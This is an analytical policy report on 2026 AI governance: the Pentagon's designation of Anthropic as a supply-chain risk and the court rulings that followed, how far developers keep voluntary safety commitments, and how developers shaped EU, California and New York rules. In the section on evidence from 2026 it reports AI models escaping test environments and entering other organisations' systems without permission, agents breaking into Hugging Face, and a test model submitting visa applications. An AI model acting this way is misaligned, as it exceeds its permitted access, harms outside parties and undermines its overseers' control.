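The 2010 law lets the defence secretary skip the usual procedure for suspending a contractor, but the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. Department regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

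Hegseth asserted in his determination that nothing less intrusive would work, but neither the determination nor the letters to Congress discussed any alternative. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract. The assessment was four pages long and dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

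Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might hide a flaw in a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic, which Michael's memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

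### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations had separate legal bases, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
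| Early ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation and both directives | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Latest known stage | Government's appeal against the March ruling, on hold as of August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, undecided on 20 November |

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had violated due process by denying it notice and a chance to respond. Lin also read the 2010 law's definition as covering covert sabotage, not an open dispute over contract terms, so Anthropic fell outside it.

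The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Judge Lin rejected this because the two bans had been in place for two years, during which officials gave the company clearances and praised its work. She also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential. That threat proves little by itself, because a department can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. Michael's friendly email is harder to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat."

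The D.C. Circuit gave the department much more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk.

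The courts applied different statutes, so both can be right about what their statute says. They disagree more directly about the Constitution, since the D.C. majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. They also differ on how much evidence the department needs. Lin wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. majority treated the department's prediction as a judgement that the department was responsible for making.

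The outcome looks harsh on Anthropic when compared with another case from the same summer. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the department should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Five weeks later, the same court upheld the immediate exclusion of Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance. Hesai's win was limited, though, because the court left the label in place while the department reconsidered.

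The California ruling stopped most of the agencies in the case from enforcing Trump's government-wide ban, but it did not restore Anthropic's defence business. In September Michael said that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed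 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

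OpenAI accepted wording that allowed its systems to be used for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it was adding an explicit statement that the department would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei, whose rival company had just lost the department as a customer, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

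Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits on paper, but Anthropic insisted on bans that would apply even to lawful uses, while OpenAI relied more on existing law and technical safeguards. A safeguard that blocks a request may restrain the military better than a clause the developer cannot enforce. But if the contract permits every lawful use, officials can demand that the developer remove a safeguard that blocks one. A developer that runs such safeguards also has more control over a deployed system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so it is odd that the department feared interference from Anthropic in particular.

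### Did earlier cooperation give the government leverage?

Anthropic had more to lose because it already worked with the government, but the Pentagon agreement was only a small part of the potential loss. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Most of the loss would therefore have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express doubts about being associated with it.

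A developer with no military contract could face similar pressure if many of its customers were defence contractors. Not working with the Pentagon would have reduced Anthropic's exposure, but probably not by much unless it also avoided selling to large American companies.

Anthropic's government work also helped it in court. Lin relied on the clearances, the positive feedback and two years without a recorded supply-chain concern to conclude that the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. Agencies kept working with the company, and in April news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. But none of this persuaded the D.C. majority.

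### Was the department only choosing a supplier?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Military planners need to know what a system will do and whether they may use it. The department was entitled to choose another AI vendor, as Lin agreed, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

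This argument justifies ending the contract, but it does not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. It better explains the formal designation, because the department said that ordinary procurement powers would not cover Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin found existing rules that seemed to cover subcontractors, and noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

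The dispute provides little direct evidence on whether governments should test models before release, since Anthropic never refused testing. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before using it. But the case may affect how frank developers are with officials. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who worked at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer that has read the memo may hesitate to tell the government that its model is unreliable for some task.

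### Designation as a sanction

The threat of designation did not get the department the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept both bans, and the department lost access to a product whose capabilities Hegseth had praised. The threat may have worked better as a warning to others. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors generally.

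Speed gave the government a large advantage. The formal determination came four days after Hegseth's post. Anthropic did not receive the department's decision on whether to reconsider until about 4 June. The D.C. Circuit did not rule until 25 September, about three weeks after the 180-day period for removing Claude had ended. Even if the full court sides with Anthropic, it cannot restore the defence work the company lost in the meantime, and Lin's ruling leaves the department free to keep buying from Anthropic's rivals.

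## Do developers keep voluntary commitments?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic within days of a failed negotiation, but a government has much less power over a developer that signs a promise and then neglects it. Developers have kept such promises unevenly since 2023. Most large developers have published safety policies and described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. They have given much less evidence that they protect model weights or reward outsiders who report flaws.

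### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

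The first version, from July 2023, applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and all other models already released. A signatory behind the leaders could therefore have had no covered models. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

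The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with four. The table shows the six highest scorers and Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Joint Commitment in 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Points for model-weight security | Signed the Joint Commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 | Yes |
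| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 | No |
| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | | Yes |

Companies did worst on model-weight security, with an average score of 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but its scores for individual companies average 17.) The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

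A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights but kept quiet because a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own and had little to protect.

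The high scores also need careful reading. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them received the points automatically because they made no models that produced either. The other eight averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

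Wang and colleagues also scored vague commitments leniently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

The scores cannot show whether signing changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a government that signs up companies that are already careful may see high compliance but very little added safety.

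### Seoul's deadline and what followed it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, at what level it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

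Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. By the end of March, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. That left eight of the 20 without one, including Mistral AI and Samsung.

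xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company promised a final version within three months. The final version took six, until 20 August 2025. In the meantime xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and had described the first release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

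These disputes are hard to settle because the Seoul text calls for transparency but does not require a report on launch day. It also lets companies decide whether terms such as "frontier" or "experimental" apply to a release. xAI's late framework is the only one of the three cases in which a company clearly missed a deadline it had set itself.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if others carried on. That may well be true, and economists describe the same free-rider problem in voluntary pollution agreements. But a promise to stop gives the public little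 protection if the company drops it once competition makes it hard to keep.

### The evidence from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that had published or updated frameworks during 2025. Only three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so publishing one has become much more common.

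Events later in the year tested companies' controls. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

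All three companies had promised in 2023 to test their models for cyber abilities and for the ability to control other systems. They were more or less keeping that promise when the incidents happened. An assessor who checked only whether tests took place would rate them fully compliant, even though the tests put outsiders at risk. But the public knows about these incidents partly because the companies disclosed them.

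The evidence about OpenAI is more troubling. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI scored highest in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it missed five indicators, including one on whether its trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. Those teams work on more than model security, so the score did not predict the break-in, but it does suggest that a company can publish a great deal about safety while its safety staff have little power to delay a test.

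### What the six companies signed in September 2026

These incidents, and calls from some AI executives to slow development, led to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted it, according to reports relayed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

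Trump signed the document on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes most of the text, which has "four layers of controls and audits":

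1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
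4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Public companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts. It is sensible for AI too, because a manager would have to hide a failed control from an internal team, an outsider and the board. The AI developers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

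The text leaves out several things that earlier pledges included. It does not mention the security of model weights, where companies had the weakest record after 2023 and where Meta, whose chief executive reportedly drafted the text, had scored zero. Auditors' reports go to the board, and no one is required to publish them. The text also has no promise like the one made in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce. A company could receive a bad audit, report it to its directors, start work on the problem and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of the four points.

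There is no penalty for a breach either. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories accepted that the steps might eventually become law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

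### What has happened since

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers to report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and on "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, it did not discuss new laws or rules.

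The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Developers may hesitate to report embarrassing incidents to him promptly, because his memo on Anthropic held some of the company's frank questions against it.

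The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The White House then announced the deadlines below (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
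| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

By early December the accord had produced a task force, a commissioned report and a schedule. The schedule is an improvement because outsiders can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor, provided the companies announce their choices.

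But the order of the dates limits what the first reviews can find. The auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are to judge the controls against are ready. A board that meets on 31 January may learn that the standards exist, but is unlikely to learn whether the company meets them. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it will probably have to form a view of the accord before any full audit is available.

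### What makes a promise easier to keep and harder to break

The simplest remedy is for developers to make commitments that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state each commitment's goal and the evidence that would show they had met it. A promise of "robust internal controls" includes neither. A company could instead promise that no model would have internet access during a hacking test unless two named managers approved it, and that it would report every unapproved connection within three days. An auditor could check this against the test logs, and a journalist could at least ask for the number of reports.

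They also recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company, and the accord falls slightly short of this. Nvidia trains some frontier models but mainly sells the chips that other companies use for theirs, so "controls" might reasonably mean something different at Nvidia than at OpenAI. If all six companies write their own minimum standards, each could comply by meeting a different standard.

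Deadlines appear to help. Most of the 2023 commitments had no dates, so companies could say that work was under way, while a burst of publications came in the weeks around the Seoul deadline. But deadlines do more to get documents published than to improve safety. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft that did not apply to any model it was building, and an AI company could similarly hire an auditor by 31 December and give it almost nothing to examine.

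Publication gives people outside the company a reason to keep checking. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months after a pledge, listing what each company did to meet each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. The report on the Joint Commitment would be due on 29 March 2027. The companies could leave out details that would help an attacker and still publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope, how many serious failures it found and how many remained open.

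An auditor's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss it. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report could cost it $25 million, and the auditor would know this without any threat from the developer. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to independent directors, which helps, but those directors do not control the appointment. It would be safer if the board committee hired the auditor for a fixed term, and if a company that ended the contract early had to publish the auditor's account of why. A regulator could also choose the auditor, but this would be slower and would probably mean less technical expertise, since few organisations can yet do this work.

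Legal liability for false statements can give a voluntary promise some force. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A large developer can still weaken a promise, but if it makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

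At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission could play a role because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the commission's chairman helps lead the task force. However, Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. Investors can also sue over false statements in a company's share offering. That may be why Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in plainer terms than most of the industry's pledges do, although the company had often spoken publicly about such risks before.

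Vague promises make companies harder to hold liable, because a court would struggle to find that a company lied about having "robust" controls. A government that wants companies to be liable for what they say therefore has to specify what they must say, which is close to writing a disclosure law.

Lawsuits over the harm itself also put pressure on developers, and they do not depend on the wording of a pledge. OpenAI faces a proposed class action under a California computer-crime statute over the Hugging Face break-in. Such a case can compensate victims and frighten other developers, but only after the damage has happened.

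### Does voluntary action come faster, or does it replace the law?

Defenders of voluntary commitments reasonably argue that legislatures are slow and know little about frontier AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues are more critical of the 2023 pledges, but they also see advantages in voluntary commitments, which let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and use one approach in several countries.

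The accord went from an idea at a dinner to a signed document in about a week, while California spent months on SB 53. The wait after signing is about the same for both. The accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after Trump and the companies signed it. SB 53, which California enacted exactly one year earlier, took effect after 94 days, with penalties. Voluntary action saved the time that legislators spend arguing over a text, but those arguments usually produce some of what the accord lacks, such as definitions and consequences.

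The flexibility of voluntary commitments had mixed results. It let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop safety frameworks before any law specified how, which gave the other Seoul signatories examples to work from. It also let companies decide which releases their commitments covered, and later relax the promises they found hardest to keep.

Critics object that pledges take the place of law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On the day of the accord, opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that day that technical advances had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

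The accord probably did not defeat a law that would otherwise have passed soon, because Congress was already at an impasse and Trump already opposed federal legislation. It may still make the next bill harder to pass, since opponents can cite it. The earlier pledges did not prevent legislation everywhere. The EU adopted its AI Act after the 2023 White House commitments, and California enacted SB 53 after the Seoul commitments, requiring large developers to have safety frameworks like those pledged in Seoul. Pledges seem most likely to displace a law where its supporters are already weak, as they are in Washington.

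The argument that governments should learn from voluntary action before legislating depends on someone publishing the results. After the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of company documents and found no public evidence for almost half of what they sought. Legislators who wanted to know how well developers protected their weights learned almost nothing. The accord could produce better evidence, because six auditors examining similar controls would find out which ones fail and why. If their reports go only to six boards, Congress will have to decide without that evidence whether to turn the four steps into law.

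## How have developers shaped the binding rules?

Developers have shaped binding rules mostly by making them narrower. They did not stop legislation in the EU, California or New York, but in all three places the final rules demand less than earlier versions did. It is harder to establish how much of that change developers caused. The best evidence is a dated request from a company, a matching change in the text and an official's acknowledgement that the two are connected. A company's claim that it helped write a law, or a critic's claim that the industry gutted one, is much weaker evidence.

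### How the EU designates a model

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers commonly estimate this total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, but doubling the parameters raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold. Developers normally plan the parameter and token counts before training starts, so the two weeks that Article 52 allows for notifying the Commission can begin long before the model is finished.

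The provider has to prove that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it designates the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In deciding whether to do so, it considers factors such as the model's abilities, training data and number of users. It presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model, so a fairly small model could qualify because it is popular.

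Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

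Article 56, which provides for the code of practice, favours developers. The Commission's AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics may "support" the process.

Companies had tried to influence these articles well before the Act passed. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. As OpenAI wanted, Parliament's text did not class all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but it did set separate requirements for the models behind them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. Press reports linked this proposal to lobbying by the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

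The three governments lost on the main point, because the duties stayed binding. They may have narrowed the scope, since the compromise reserved the heaviest duties for models above a threshold that very few had crossed at the time. But they might have taken the same position without lobbying, to protect young national companies.

### How the code changed between drafts

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The table compares some of the provisions on safety and security.

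| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six in the first draft, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Protection of model weights | Third draft: at least the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND | A goal that each company sets, which must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state |
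| Outside evaluation before release | Third draft: required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Number of safety and security commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 |

The last row makes the change look larger than it was, because the chairs merged some commitments. The change to security is more important, because an outsider can compare a company's defences with a published scale but would find it much harder to judge them against a goal that the company wrote. The narrower list of risks also gave companies more discretion. They must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they do not have to assess discrimination every time.

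The requirement for outside evaluation remained despite objections from technology trade groups. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Few organisations do this work, so companies may often use the second exception.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that large technology companies had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They noted that the chairs held special workshops for model developers, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. This is good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that it led to a weaker code. Other factors could also have weakened the code, since the chairs had to keep it within the limits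 of the AI Act and, as Bloomberg reported in April 2025, the US government was pressing the European Commission to drop it.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

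Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed despite having voiced similar worries about copyright and trade secrets. Since the Act binds both companies, they may have valued the Commission's goodwill differently.

The Commission advertises lighter paperwork for companies that sign the code. Signing also gives them some protection, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, so a company could in theory follow the code and still lose a case.

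The Commission promised that the AI Office would at first treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Four months is too short a time to judge enforcement by fines. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening proceedings under another EU technology law, the Digital Services Act. Until the Commission decides a first case, nobody can be sure how strictly it will interpret the goals that companies set for themselves.

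### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The clearest example of a developer changing a bill is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent a letter offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener's August amendments removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue, and he said publicly that he had accepted amendments Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

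Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so Anthropic's improvements to the bill never became law. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the trade association CCIA attributed the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom had objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in dangerous settings. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics feared that a fixed threshold would go out of date, covering routine work while missing smaller models with worrying abilities.

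Newsom then asked a group of experts to design a better approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as much narrower than the old one. The state Senate had passed it 37–0. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* called the bill's signing the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

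The table compares both California bills with New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
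| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, the test that Newsom had criticised. It imposes fewer duties and smaller penalties than SB 1047, which allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new bill also dropped a requirement to disclose details of testing, and that the changes satisfied some critics but not all.

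The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed the requirement late in the process, in September, even though Newsom's experts had spoken well of independent assessment. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after those amendments. No public record shows who asked for the removal. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment a year later all promised to hire outside auditors, so cost or practicality seems a poor reason for having dropped the requirement.

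### Does California accept compliance with federal standards?

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a testing agreement with a federal agency. Developers could then have met most of a state law's requirements through voluntary cooperation. California accepts compliance with other rules in place of its own only for incident reports.

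SB 53 contains a much smaller version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard and does so meets the state's reporting duty, but it must still publish a safety framework and obey it. OpenAI welcomed this as a path to harmony with federal rules, though the provision gave the company only a small part of what it wanted, and its letter may not have had any effect.

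The provision may matter more if the White House task force publishes strict enough guidance for its planned warning system. California could then accept reports made under that guidance in place of the ones it requires. That would give developers a reason to ask for federal rules that are just strict enough to qualify.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) was written while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was still considering the bill. She signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature would amend it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York governors often sign bills on this condition, which gives opponents a second chance to change a bill after both chambers have approved it.

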